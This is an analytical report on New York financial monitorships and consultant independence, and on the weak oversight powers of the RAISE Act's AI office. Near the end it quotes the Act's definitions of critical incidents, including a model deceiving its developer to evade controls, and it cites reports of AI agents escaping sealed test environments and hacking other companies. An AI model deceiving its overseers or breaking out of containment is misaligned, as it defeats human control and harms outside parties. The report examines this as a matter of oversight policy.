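The Department's 2019 order against Standard Chartered lists no illegal payments after July 2014. The Department recognised significant improvements from about that year, including new legal and compliance leaders and stronger sanctions controls. The bank dismissed seven employees after reviewing their conduct, and fourteen others connected with the misconduct had already left.

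The monitorship ended on 31 December 2018, more than six years after the bank had agreed to a two-year term. Standard Chartered's *Expiration of DFS Monitorship* (2018) reported that the Department had acknowledged enough progress "that a monitor is no longer necessary". The next day the bank took on an independent consultant for up to a year, with a possible second year, to help complete the remedial work required by the 2012 and 2014 orders. The Department also chose the consultant, so its oversight continued in a lighter form.

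### Deutsche Bank

Between April 2015 and July 2020, Deutsche Bank paid the Department about $1.58 billion in five settlements. One, for $205 million in 2018, concerned foreign-exchange trading, according to MLex's *Deutsche Bank's Epstein, Danske settlement flashy for regulator, relatively cheap for bank*. The other four show how the misconduct overlapped with the monitorships.

| Date of order | Misconduct | Period of misconduct | Penalty | Monitor |
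|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Manipulation of benchmark interest rates | 2005 to 2009 | $600 million | New monitor |
| November 2015 | Hidden dollar payments for parties under sanctions | 1999 to 2006 | $200 million | New monitor for money-laundering and sanctions controls |
| January 2017 | Mirror trades that moved money out of Russia | 2011 to February 2015 | $425 million | Monitor for money-laundering controls, for up to two years |
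| July 2020 | Jeffrey Epstein's accounts and two correspondent banks | Epstein: August 2013 to December 2018 | $150 million | Existing monitor stays |

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39, 44 and 44-a* explains the mirror trades. A company in Moscow would buy Russian shares through Deutsche Bank, typically paying the equivalent of $2 million to $3 million in roubles. A related company would sell the same number of those shares at the same price for dollars through the bank's London branch, often on the same day. The two companies usually lost a little money in fees, but their owners had turned roubles in Russia into dollars abroad. More than $10 billion passed through New York in these trades and in similar ones whose other half probably took place at another bank.

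Each trade could look ordinary on its own. To detect the scheme, a rule would have to match trades in two offices by share, quantity and price, and then establish that the buyer and seller were related. Deutsche Bank had no automated system for monitoring suspicious securities trades, but it did have a reporting tool that could have shown both trades if someone had applied the right filters.

The bank's staff also missed several plainer warnings. In November 2011 a Russian business newspaper described a very similar scheme and named one of the bank's customers, and several managers received the article by email. In January 2014 another European bank asked whether a different customer was suspicious. The Moscow supervisor who replied was helping to run the scheme and appears to have taken bribes for it. A senior compliance employee in New York never answered the European bank's later enquiry,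 explaining that they had "too many jobs".

No monitor appointed under the 2015 orders could have caught the mirror trades in progress. The bank discovered the scheme in February 2015, two months before the first of those orders, and reported its early findings to the Department. But the bank had already agreed in writing with the Department's predecessor, in October 2005, to reform its money-laundering controls. The case is therefore stronger evidence of the weakness of written agreements and ordinary supervision than of how well monitors work.

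The Department then demanded another monitorship, which Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank Ends N.Y. Mirror-Trade Probe for $425 Million* counted as the bank's sixth in the United States. The monitor would examine how management had allowed the trades to continue and whether the bank's worldwide anti-money-laundering controls and compliance staff were adequate.

Accounts differ on how this monitorship began. Levine describes it as an expiring monitorship that the Department extended in 2017 and again in 2019, whereas MLex traces the monitor in place in 2020 to the 2017 settlement. Both could be right, because in January 2017 the Department said it would consider giving the new work to one of the two monitors already at the bank.

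#### Failures while the monitors were in place

Deutsche Bank's relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, a financier convicted in 2008 of a sex offence involving a minor, overlapped with the monitorships. It began in August 2013 and ended in December 2018, about three years after the bank agreed to a monitor for its money-laundering controls. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020), the bank ended the relationship after further bad press.

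Deutsche Bank had rated Epstein as high-risk from the start and monitored his accounts more closely than most, but the Department faulted it for not adapting this monitoring to the particular danger he posed. He made more than 120 transfers, totaling $2.65 million, to beneficiaries of a trust, including people the press had named as alleged accomplices in his earlier crimes. The transfers averaged about $22,000, while a relationship manager expected $100 million or more to pass through the accounts. A useful rule would have been based on who received the money, because one based only on unusually large payments would probably have missed these transfers.

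In January 2015 a bank committee reviewed the relationship and let it continue on conditions, including that staff watch the accounts for unusual activity. Senior executives received the conditions, but apparently some of the people who managed the relationship did not, and business carried on as before. A monitor could have discovered this by choosing a few high-risk customers and following each decision from the committee to the people who had to carry it out, but could easily have missed it by reviewing only the bank's policies and organisation.

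Deutsche Bank's dealings with the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank mostly came too early to count against the monitors. Bloomberg's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* (2020) reported that Deutsche Bank cleared dollars for the branch, and that a senior compliance director recommended in September 2014 that it close the account if matters got worse. The relationship ended in October 2015, according to the law firm Willkie (2020), and Deutsche Bank agreed to the monitor for money-laundering controls the following month. Only the monitor from the April 2015 settlement could have been in place earlier, and that settlement concerned interest rates.

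By July 2020 the Department was pleased with Deutsche Bank's progress. Willkie (2020) reported that the Department gave substantial weight to the bank's "exemplary cooperation" and corrective measures, but required it to keep working with the monitor. NYU's compliance blog added that the Department did not then intend to extend the monitorship again. The bank admitted that it had been wrong to accept Epstein as a customer and that its processes had been weak, according to OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*.

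The Federal Reserve was less satisfied, and in July 2023 it fined Deutsche Bank about $186 million. Willkie (2023) reported that about $140 million of this was for violating the Federal Reserve's own orders of 2015 and 2017. The remaining $46 million concerned Danske's Estonian branch. As the Federal Reserve recounted in 2023, the 2015 order required an outside firm to review the bank's sanctions compliance every year. Almost eight years later, the Federal Reserve was still ordering the bank to complete the review.

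The Federal Reserve's orders were separate from the Department's, so breaking them does not prove that the Department's monitors failed. But both authorities wanted better controls over much the same business. If the monitors had brought about lasting improvements by 2020, such a large penalty for unfinished work would be surprising.

It is less clear what the monitors discovered. Deutsche Bank already had two monitors when the Department settled the mirror-trading case in January 2017, but the Department reported no finding by either of them. The monitors may have found a good deal that the Department kept confidential. On the public evidence, they contributed by supervising repairs, which were slow.

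### Coinbase

Coinbase's problems were well known when its monitor arrived in April 2022. Many of the alerts in its backlog were months old by the end of 2021, and more than 14,000 customers were waiting for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks required for high-risk customers.

Coinbase's backlog grew because new alerts arrived faster than employees could review them. Its customers made twenty-five times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020, and the company had neither the staff nor the software to keep up. It also often knew too little about its customers to judge their transactions. The file on an ordinary customer had historically contained little more than a copy of a photo ID, and before December 2020 many customers did not have a properly considered risk rating.

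In the spring of 2021, someone posing as a company's employee opened a Coinbase account in the company's name and asked Coinbase to multiply its daily withdrawal limit by fifty. Coinbase agreed, although nobody had yet used the account. The fraudster then moved more than $150 million into it from the company's bank, converted the money into cryptocurrency and sent it elsewhere, all on the same day. Coinbase learned of the theft six days later, when the bank called. Investigators eventually recovered the money.

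#### The failed clean-up

In late 2021 Coinbase told the Department that it could clear the alerts by the end of February 2022. It hired more than a thousand contractors to do the work, and in April it reported that the backlog was gone. By then its own quality reviewers had found serious errors in some of the contractors' work.

In May Coinbase hired an audit firm to check the work of three contractors who had together closed about 73,000 alerts. The firm reported in July that more than half of the alerts it sampled had failed the quality check. In the worst sample, of 186 alerts of one type, 96 per cent failed.

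Coinbase did not tell the Department about the bad reviews until July, about four months after its own reviewers had noticed them and five months after it had signed the agreement that brought in the monitor. That month it decided to re-review about 11,000 of the alerts. In August, after discussing the problem with the monitor, it decided to re-review about 41,000 more, from a contractor whose sample had a 73 per cent failure rate. Together these covered about 52,000 of the 73,000 alerts, and the Department recorded no similar decision for the rest.

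The monitor had been at Coinbase for only three months by July, and the company's own staff and the audit firm, not the monitor, discovered the bad reviews. The monitor may have influenced the larger decision, in August. But the audit result was so poor that Coinbase might well have reviewed those alerts again without outside advice.

The monitor reported to the Department in August 2022 that Coinbase had improved its systems but had more to do. Coinbase had introduced a new risk-rating system for new customers, upgraded the software its investigators used and hired senior compliance staff. By January 2023 it had completed the first stage of the repeat review.

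Other weaknesses remained. In July 2022 Coinbase and its affiliates still had more than 10,000 customers waiting for enhanced checks, down from more than 14,000 at the end of 2021. The company was also slow to update its information on older customers, and had not restricted all of their accounts in the meantime. It had no rule that raised customers' risk ratings for using software that hides their location, although people in sanctioned countries can use such software to pass as customers from elsewhere.

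The settlement in January 2023 imposed the penalty and required the compliance spending, so neither can have caused the progress made in 2022, although the prospect of a settlement might have. The monitorship was due to end in January 2024 unless the Department extended it.

### What would have happened without a monitor

The monitors look fairly successful in a before-and-after comparison, though they were only one of several new pressures on each company. The Department's 2019 order lists no illegal payments at Standard Chartered after July 2014, and Coinbase's compliance systems were better in August 2022 than in February.

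Standard Chartered is the clearest example of how hard it is to separate a monitor's effect from that of other oversight. The settlement that brought in the monitor also brought in the Department's examiners. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) added its own order and a $100 million penalty, and the bank signed an agreement with federal prosecutors that later included a second monitor. When the bank finally shut off online access from Iran, the Department and other agencies were already investigating the payments. Fear of that investigation alone could explain the decision.

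Deutsche Bank had to satisfy even more supervisors. Besides having American monitors, it settled the mirror-trading case with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority for about £163 million (Deutsche Bank, 2017). The authority noted that the bank had already committed significant resources to improving its controls.

Coinbase had hired its contractors under a plan made before it had a monitor. Its backlog also depended on how much its customers traded. If trading fell in 2022, fewer new alerts would have arrived, and catching up would have been easier regardless of who was advising the company.

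Comparing these companies with others that had no monitor would not solve the problem. Because the Department reserves monitors for companies that need outside help, monitored companies would probably have more violations than their rivals afterwards even if the monitors helped a great deal. Weaknesses persisted for years at National Bank of Pakistan, which had no monitor, but its one small branch is a poor match for Deutsche Bank.

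The number of violations is also an awkward measure of success, because a good monitor finds more of them. Standard Chartered's $300 million penalty in 2014 is evidence both that the monitor was doing the job well and that the bank had failed to repair its controls during two years of monitoring.

Standard Chartered offers the closest thing to a fair comparison between a monitor and the Department's own examiners. The 2012 settlement called for both to work at the bank at the same time, and the Department credited the monitor with discovering the faulty rules. This suggests that the monitor added something to ordinary examination. However, the examiners may have left that work to the monitor, whose task specifically included the monitoring system, and they might have found the same errors if given the same data, time and instructions.

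A better test would need results that the Department has not published in these orders. If a monitor ran a bank's old payments through the bank's software when the monitor arrived and every year after that, the share of alerts the software missed would show whether the controls were improving. Comparing those figures with the same figures from similar banks without monitors would give some idea of how much of the improvement was due to the monitor.

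## Whether a monitor paid by the company can be independent

Between 2013 and 2015 three consulting firms paid the Department a total of $50 million after it found that they had removed or softened passages in reports to regulators. The banks covered by the reports had chosen the firms, directly or through their lawyers, and paid for the work. None of the firms was acting as a monitor, so their conduct doesn't prove that the Department's own monitors were lenient. But it shows what can happen when the bank chooses the firm, which is relevant to the template argument's claim that monitors succeed because of how the Department chooses and directs them.

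A monitor depends on the company for fees and for access to staff and records. Once the job ends, the monitor's firm will probably want work from other companies in the same industry, whose managers may prefer a reviewer with a reputation for tact. The regulator relies on the monitor's report because its own staff don't have time to repeat the work. *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License* describes the monitor's allegiance as split, since the monitor reports to both the company and the government.

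A monitor's reputation gives it a reason to resist pressure from the company that pays it. Flanagan (2013), testifying to the Senate for the accounting firm PwC, said that the firm had built its brand on integrity, objectivity and professionalism. A firm that markets itself as independent has a lot to lose if someone catches it slanting a report. However, the Department took between four and eight years to penalise the three firms, and regulators relied on their reports in the meantime.

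### Three altered reports

In 2004 Standard Chartered agreed with its New York regulators to hire an independent consultant to review its money-laundering controls, and the bank chose Deloitte Financial Advisory Services. Deloitte drafted a recommendation about how banks could misuse cover payments, which are transfers between banks that may omit details of the customers behind them. It removed the recommendation from its final report mainly because the bank objected, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*. Standard Chartered was using cover payments to hide Iranian business at the time, so the recommendation could have pointed regulators towards the misconduct.

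The Department found no evidence that Deloitte knew of the bank's violations or helped to conceal them. But a senior Deloitte employee had also broken the Banking Law by emailing the bank two confidential reports about money-laundering controls at other client banks. In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and, as the Associated Press' *Regulators say Deloitte unit agrees to 1-year ban* (2013) reported, to take no new consulting work at state-regulated banks for a year.

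Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ hired PwC to count its payments to countries under sanctions. Compliance Week reported that PwC's team learned in the eleventh month of a twelve-month engagement that bank employees had instructions to strip revealing information from payment messages. PwC wrote in its draft that it would have used a different approach if it had known this at the start. According to Posner (2014), it would have recommended a forensic review of the bank's wire transfers.

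The bank asked PwC to take this out, and PwC replaced it with a statement that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data. PwC had originally attributed that conclusion to the bank, as Business Standard reported, but presented it as its own in the final version. Orrick's *New York Announces Latest Action Against A Bank Consulting Firm* (2014) adds that PwC also removed the English translation of the stripping instructions.

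Regulators lifted a supervisory order against the bank in late 2008, which allowed it to buy a $9 billion stake in Morgan Stanley during the financial crisis. Posner cites a *New York Times* article reporting that regulators might have lacked the confidence to let the deal proceed if PwC had not altered its report.

In August 2014 PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year ban on new consulting work that needed the Department's approval. PwC said its report was detailed and had disclosed the relevant facts. Posner notes that the settlement apparently found no violation of law and gives only one side of the story. That November the bank agreed to pay a further $315 million for pressuring the consultants, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014).

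The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) gives the fullest account of how a consultant softens a report. Standard Chartered's lawyers hired Promontory in April 2010 to find past payments that might have broken sanctions. The Department relied partly on this work in deciding how to settle with the bank in 2012.

Promontory made some changes at its client's request. It had written in a draft that certain transactions "should be called to the attention of authorities". A lawyer for the bank found this alarming, so in the final version Promontory merely suggested that the authorities might be interested in the transactions. Promontory also deleted the names of several branches and the number and value of their payments, after the bank warned that American authorities might ask questions about them. On a call in January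 2011, the bank's counsel told Promontory to stop labelling one category of payments "potential violations".

Promontory made other choices without the bank asking. Its staff charted potential violations over time. They included the chart for Jersey, where the number was falling, but left out those for Dubai, where it had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004, as Promontory's own lawyers later confirmed. An analyst had predicted "strong pushback" from the bank against such "painful information". In February 2011 an employee noticed that two payments were missing from a report already sent to regulators, and Promontory never disclosed them.

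Promontory could reasonably defend some edits. Its employees testified that the bank's lawyers had told them to avoid the word "violation" because it resembled a technical term used by the federal sanctions office, and because consultants should not make legal judgments. Export Law Blog's *NYDFS Disciplines Consulting Group for Engaging in Legal Analysis* accused the Department of overreaching. But the dispute over legal vocabulary does not explain why Promontory showed the falling numbers and left out the rising ones. Some of its witnesses were also hard to believe. One managing director testified that he took "sterile", in an email about renaming a table, to mean "factually accurate".

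On 3 August 2015 the Department announced that it would deny Promontory access to confidential supervisory information until further notice. Promontory vowed to go to court, American Banker reported, but settled two weeks later. In the settlement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, it agreed to pay $15 million and to take no new engagements requiring such information for six months, though it could continue existing ones. Promontory conceded only that some of its actions had fallen short of the Department's "current requirements" for consultants, which leaves open whether those requirements had applied in 2010.

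The Department didn't license any of these firms as consultants, but it could still keep them from working at the banks. Under section 36(10) of the Banking Law, it may withdraw a consultant's access to confidential supervisory information. Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015) notes that virtually all consulting and monitoring at supervised institutions requires such access. An agency that copied the Department's rules for reviewers would need a comparable way to enforce them.

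### The code of conduct

The Deloitte settlement produced a code of conduct that the Department intended to apply to every independent consultant hired under one of its orders or agreements. According to Accounting Today, it had these main provisions:

- The bank and the consultant disclose all the work the consultant did for the bank in the previous three years. (American Banker's *What the Deloitte Crackdown Means for Banks* gives one year.)
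- The engagement letter requires the consultant to reach its conclusions by its own judgment, not the bank's.
- The final report lists the bank's employees who made substantive comments on drafts of the findings, conclusions or recommendations.
- The consultant tells the Department about any material disagreement with the bank.
- The consultant and the bank keep records of recommendations that the bank did not adopt, and give them to the Department.
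- The Department meets the consultant at least monthly, and may speak to the consultant without the bank present.

The consultant must also have procedures to protect confidential supervisory material, which would have covered the emails Deloitte sent to Standard Chartered. Delston, a consultant quoted by American Banker, thought the code might help his profession by making explicit what many consultants already did.

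Under the rules on disagreements and rejected recommendations, the Department would have known in the Deloitte case that the bank disliked the passage on cover payments, and could have asked why. The rules would have helped less in the PwC case, because a list of people who commented on a draft does not show what they changed. The Department partly closed this gap in 2015 by requiring Promontory to document every change it made to a report at the suggestion of a client or the client's lawyers.

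That record would not have included the Dubai charts, because Promontory's staff left them out when they anticipated complaints. It also would not have included work that a consultant chose not to do. In the PwC settlement, the Department quoted emails from a team leader who repeatedly suggested that more analysis in certain areas might reveal wrongdoing and should be avoided. A regulator would have to look at the consultant's working papers and early plans, or repeat part of the review itself, to catch such omissions.

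### Selection, reporting and later work

When the Department selects the monitor, the company cannot choose a lenient one. Standard Chartered's reviewers allow a rough comparison. Deloitte and Promontory, which worked for the bank or its lawyers, toned down their reports. The monitor the Department selected under the 2012 settlement found that the bank's detection rules did not work and told the Department. This is good evidence that selection by the Department helps, but the three had different tasks, and by 2012 the bank had come close to losing its licence, so it had more reason to accept unfavourable findings. Outsiders also saw Promontory's drafts but not the monitor's, so they could have missed similar changes to the monitor's reports. The Department has less incentive to investigate a reviewer it chose than one the company chose.

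Selection by the Department also creates a dependence on it. A monitoring firm that hopes for more appointments has a reason to please the Department, perhaps by finding enough problems to justify another year of monitoring. It may also be slow to report that the Department's examiners overlooked something obvious.

Private meetings with the regulator would probably have helped most in the PwC case. The team learned of the stripping instructions about a month before the engagement was due to end, and a monthly meeting would have given it an early chance to mention them. But meetings only help if the consultant is willing to speak, so they are more useful when the Department also picked the firm or can replace it.

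Promontory's earnings show why later work appeals to a monitor. It made $54.5 million from the sanctions review and another $12.4 million from other Standard Chartered engagements between 2007 and 2014. During the review, a senior analyst wrote that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank. The code of conduct covers past engagements but, according to Accounting Today, does not limit future ones. Banning monitors from working for the same company for several years would remove one temptation with few drawbacks. Monitors could still hope for work from other banks, but a ban covering the whole industry would drive away many of the people who know enough to do the job. Ford and Hess (2009) discuss this choice of monitor as a question of competence versus credibility.

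The Department could also collect the fees from the company and pay the monitor itself, much as it funds its examiners through assessments on industry. The company would still bear the cost but could no longer show its displeasure by delaying payment or arguing over an invoice.

None of these measures deals properly with the case of Robinhood Crypto, whose consultant was in part reviewing its own earlier work. The company had a backlog of alerts because it had no automated system for monitoring transactions. Suppose the consultant had recommended such a system before the settlement, and the system later missed suspicious payments. To report this fully, the consultant would have to admit that its own advice was poor. It could soften the report without being asked, and a record of changes requested by Robinhood would not show this.

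The practical case for keeping the consultant was that it already knew the company's systems, while a new one might have needed months to learn them as customers kept trading. The Department also knew about the consultant's earlier work and could eventually replace it. But to know when to do that, the Department would have had to notice that the consultant's reports were too favorable. A better arrangement would have left the repairs with the existing consultant and paid another firm to test the parts the consultant had advised on. Coinbase's monitor had a similar conflict, although the Department had chosen it.

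### Cost and favouritism

Promontory's $54.5 million fee was more than the $50 million penalty that Coinbase paid in 2023. The fee covered a very large review of old payments, so an ordinary monitorship may cost much less. Levine describes monitorships as a significant burden on a company's time, energy and finances. The company has little power to refuse work that the monitor considers necessary, and the Department does not pay for it. A monitor who bills for time also earns more from a longer engagement, which is an awkward incentive when the Department can extend the monitorship without limit, as it could at Coinbase.

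Valuable appointments also invite favouritism, because officials may choose former colleagues or firms they hope to join. The law firm Vedder Price's *Understanding the Promontory Agreement* describes Promontory as founded by a former Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, and staffed by many former senior regulators. Former regulators understand what a regulator needs to know, but when a firm employs them, it is harder to tell whether officials chose it for expertise or out of friendship.

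Federal prosecutors faced the same suspicion when they began placing monitors in companies that had agreed to reform to avoid prosecution. Testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Larence (2009) told a House subcommittee in *Corporate Crime* that prosecutors had followed their guidance in selecting monitors. The Department could make its choices easier to check by publishing the candidates it considered, their ties to the company and its officials, and its reasons for choosing the monitor.

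### Research on whether monitorships change conduct

Most research on corporate monitors concerns federal cases. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) examined 152 agreements that prosecutors negotiated between 1993 and September 2009. GAO also interviewed prosecutors from 13 offices, 20 company representatives and 11 monitors. This is a good way to learn how prosecutors used and tracked the agreements, but interviews can't establish how the companies would have behaved without a monitor.

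Gallo, Lynch and Tomy's *Out of Site Out of Mind* (2023) examines monitors' effect on conduct more directly. According to Chicago Booth's summary of a 2021 version, the results suggest that monitors may reduce violations in the short run, but that lasting change is much harder to achieve. Deutsche Bank would fit that pattern, since it had made progress by 2020 but the Federal Reserve fined it three years later.

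Any such study is hard to interpret for the same reasons as the Department's own cases, because monitors uncover violations as well as deter them, and the authorities choose which companies get one. Even if the short-run result is right, close attention from any competent outsider might produce it. To test whether it matters who chooses the monitor, researchers would have to compare monitors chosen by a regulator with monitors chosen by the company in similar cases.

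*Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that the agreements do not prevent companies from reoffending, and cites large corporations that avoided prosecution more than once. These examples show that agreements can fail but not how often, because they leave out companies that reformed after one agreement. They are also limited as evidence about monitors, since many agreements did not include one. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of settlements without a conviction, found little empirical evidence on how federal prosecutors' settlements affect later corporate behaviour.

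Legal scholars have had doubts since at least 2009, when Ford and Hess questioned whether monitorships, as then run, did much to improve compliance. They also asked how companies and regulators could retain what a monitor had learned after the monitor left. That is difficult when few people are allowed to read the monitor's report.

### Secret reports

In February 2017 the Department refused Scantling's request for the reports by Standard Chartered's monitor, a week after he made it. It cited the confidentiality rule in section 36(10) of the Banking Law, which also covers correspondence and memoranda arising from examinations and investigations. Scantling appealed, arguing that the records were three to four years old and that the Department could black out anything still sensitive or at least list what it was withholding. He also pointed to the superintendent's power to publish such reports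 in the public interest.

Keeping a monitor's reports secret has benefits. A report may describe the exact conditions under which a bank's software raises an alert, which would help money launderers avoid detection. It may also name customers who turn out to be innocent. Employees speak more freely if they don't expect their words to be published, and a company will be more willing to open its systems if its rivals cannot study the results. Deloitte damaged this kind of trust when it leaked reports on other banks.

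But secrecy also protects the monitor and the Department from criticism. If a monitor misses something important, or the Department ignores a warning, outsiders may never learn of it. A critic of federal monitorships called the reports "entirely a black box" in the Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors*. Veronica Root Martinez of Duke University has proposed public reporting of how monitorships turn out, according to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). The federal Department of Justice has adopted the principle that monitors of state and local governments must answer to the public as well as to the court and the parties. A private company has a stronger claim to secrecy than a government does, but the public has a similar interest in knowing whether the monitor did the job.

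Publishing the final reports would have let former employees and other specialists question the conclusions much sooner, though it would not have exposed the changes that PwC and Promontory made to their drafts. The reasons for secrecy also weaken once a bank has replaced its faulty software, so the Department could publish an edited report a few years after each monitorship ends. It has already edited this kind of material in its report on Promontory, which quotes internal emails and describes individual payments but identifies the consultants only by job title and leaves out the names of the bank's customers.

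## What the RAISE Act lets the AI office do

The RAISE Act lets the AI office collect reports, charge developers for its running costs, make rules and fine a company that fails to register properly. The office has no express power to enter a developer's premises, inspect its records, examine its models or appoint a monitor, so it will have to work mostly from documents that developers write themselves. The Department's monitors, by contrast, could read a bank's internal records and test its software. Under the Act as it stands, the template argument's third premise depends on whether the office could get the powers it lacks.

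### What developers must publish or file

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Always in place; the developer reviews it at least once a year | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
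| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | The office, which may share it with other government bodies |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | The office, which may share it with other government bodies |
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, then at least every two years | The office, which publishes a list of the companies that have filed |

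The New York State Senate's text of S. 8828 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

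The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer concludes that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public may report incidents too, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

This definition could leave out incidents that a regulator would want to hear about. In September 2026 Spangler described several cases in which AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If such a break-out injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, probably only the fourth heading would require the developer to report it. The developer could argue that the agent had attacked an outsider without deceiving the developer, or that the episode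 did not show a higher catastrophic risk, and so might not report the break-out to the office.

The quarterly summaries cover a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. According to National Law Review, the Department's guidance asks for them within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. The developer sends a summary of its assessment, but no provision entitles the office to the full assessment or the test results behind it. At Standard Chartered, the monitor found the faulty detection rules by running old payments through the bank's software, and a summary of the bank's rulebook would not have revealed them.

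The office might not see a developer's full framework, because the developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, but the Act does not expressly authorize any official to read it. According to Mondaq, an earlier version required developers to make unredacted protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The 2026 amendment therefore removed a right of access that could have been useful to an examiner.

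Incident reports and reports on internal use are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. The office must consider sending them to the Attorney General. From January 2028, it will publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The office may use the annual report to recommend changes to the Act, which gives it a formal way to ask legislators for more power.

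The office may also designate a federal law or guidance document as an alternative to New York's incident reporting if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the federal standard must still send the office copies of its reports, and if it violates that standard, it also violates the RAISE Act.

### Registration and costs

As codified in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the disclosure statement is closer to an entry in a company register than to a licence, although a developer is banned from operating without one. The developer gives its names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company also lists everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 per cent or more. The developer files again if the model changes hands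 or the information materially changes.

The Act gives the office no stated grounds to refuse or revoke a registration. The office could probably reject an incomplete form, but a developer that completed it correctly and neglected its safety tests would still be registered. This is a major difference from banking, where companies accepted monitors partly because they feared losing their licences.

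The contacts are a smaller example of the same problem. They are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies, but the Act does not expressly require them to answer.

The office's funding is more generous. The Department may charge large developers for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, in "pro rata shares". The Act sets no cap and does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. The Department pays for its bank examiners in much the same way, so legislators would have a model for funding AI examiners if they ever gave the office any.

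### Two sets of penalties

The Attorney General and the office can each penalise a large developer, but for different violations. The law firm Davis Polk noted this division before legislators passed the amendment.

| | Attorney General | AI office |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A missing or non-compliant document, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework | A missing disclosure statement, false information in one, or an unpaid assessment |
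| Procedure | A civil lawsuit | Notice and a hearing |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected statement, plus any assessments owed |

The office receives the quarterly summaries and incident reports, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer breaks its framework. A developer can defend a misleading statement by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Attorney General can seek penalties under the Act only against large ones.

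A developer that went a full year without filing its disclosure statement would owe the office $365,000. Coinbase paid $50 million, about 137 times as much. For a developer only just above the Act's revenue threshold, the year's fine would be about 0.07 per cent of revenue. Sherwood News (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, a rate at which the company would take in $365,000 in about ten minutes.

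The Attorney General might be able to seek a further penalty, because a disclosure statement is arguably a document that a developer must "transmit" under the Act, and the office's fines come on top of any other penalty. A year's failure to file could then cost up to $1.365 million. A company that files on time but doesn't pay its assessment seems to face less, because the Act lets the office recover the amount owed but sets no daily fine for late payment.

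The Attorney General's penalties are modest for companies of this size. A developer would have to commit eighteen violations, each penalized at the maximum, to owe more than Coinbase paid. The Act also does not define what counts as one violation. If a developer promised in its framework to run a cybersecurity test before every release, then skipped it for three models, that could be three violations, with penalties of up to $7 million, or a single decision to stop testing, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Under the Banking Law, by contrast, a penalty can accrue for every day a violation continues. A pending bill would introduce daily fines for AI developers too, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

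A lawsuit could hurt a developer more than the fine would, because customers and investors might reconsider their dealings with a company if the Attorney General proved that it had misled the public about its safety tests. But the decision to sue is the Attorney General's, so the AI office cannot use the threat of a lawsuit as leverage on its own, whereas the Department's enforcement lawyers could use the threat to a bank's licence.

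### Whether the Department's powers come with the office

The law firm Jones Walker treated the office's place in the Department as a distinguishing feature of New York's law. The office reports to a superintendent who can examine banks and subpoena witnesses, but those powers come from statutes that specify whom they cover, and putting a new office in the Department does not widen them.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* (2026) places the Act in the General Business Law. The Banking Law's powers to conduct routine examinations, issue administrative orders and impose penalties apply mainly to the banks and licence holders it names. The Financial Services Law has a wider reach, but much of it depends on the term "financial product or service", which broadly means what supervised banks and insurers offer, together with financial products sold to consumers.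 A chatbot subscription falls into neither category. A developer that began lending money or handling payments could come under the Department's supervision for that business, but the Department would not gain a general right to inspect the developer's safety tests.

According to the New York Department of Financial Services, its cybersecurity regulation covers firms that need a licence, registration or similar authorisation under the Banking Law, the Insurance Law or the Financial Services Law. A filing under the General Business Law does not bring a firm under the regulation. OpenAI could therefore register with the AI office, which is part of the Department, without becoming subject to the Department's best-known technology rules.

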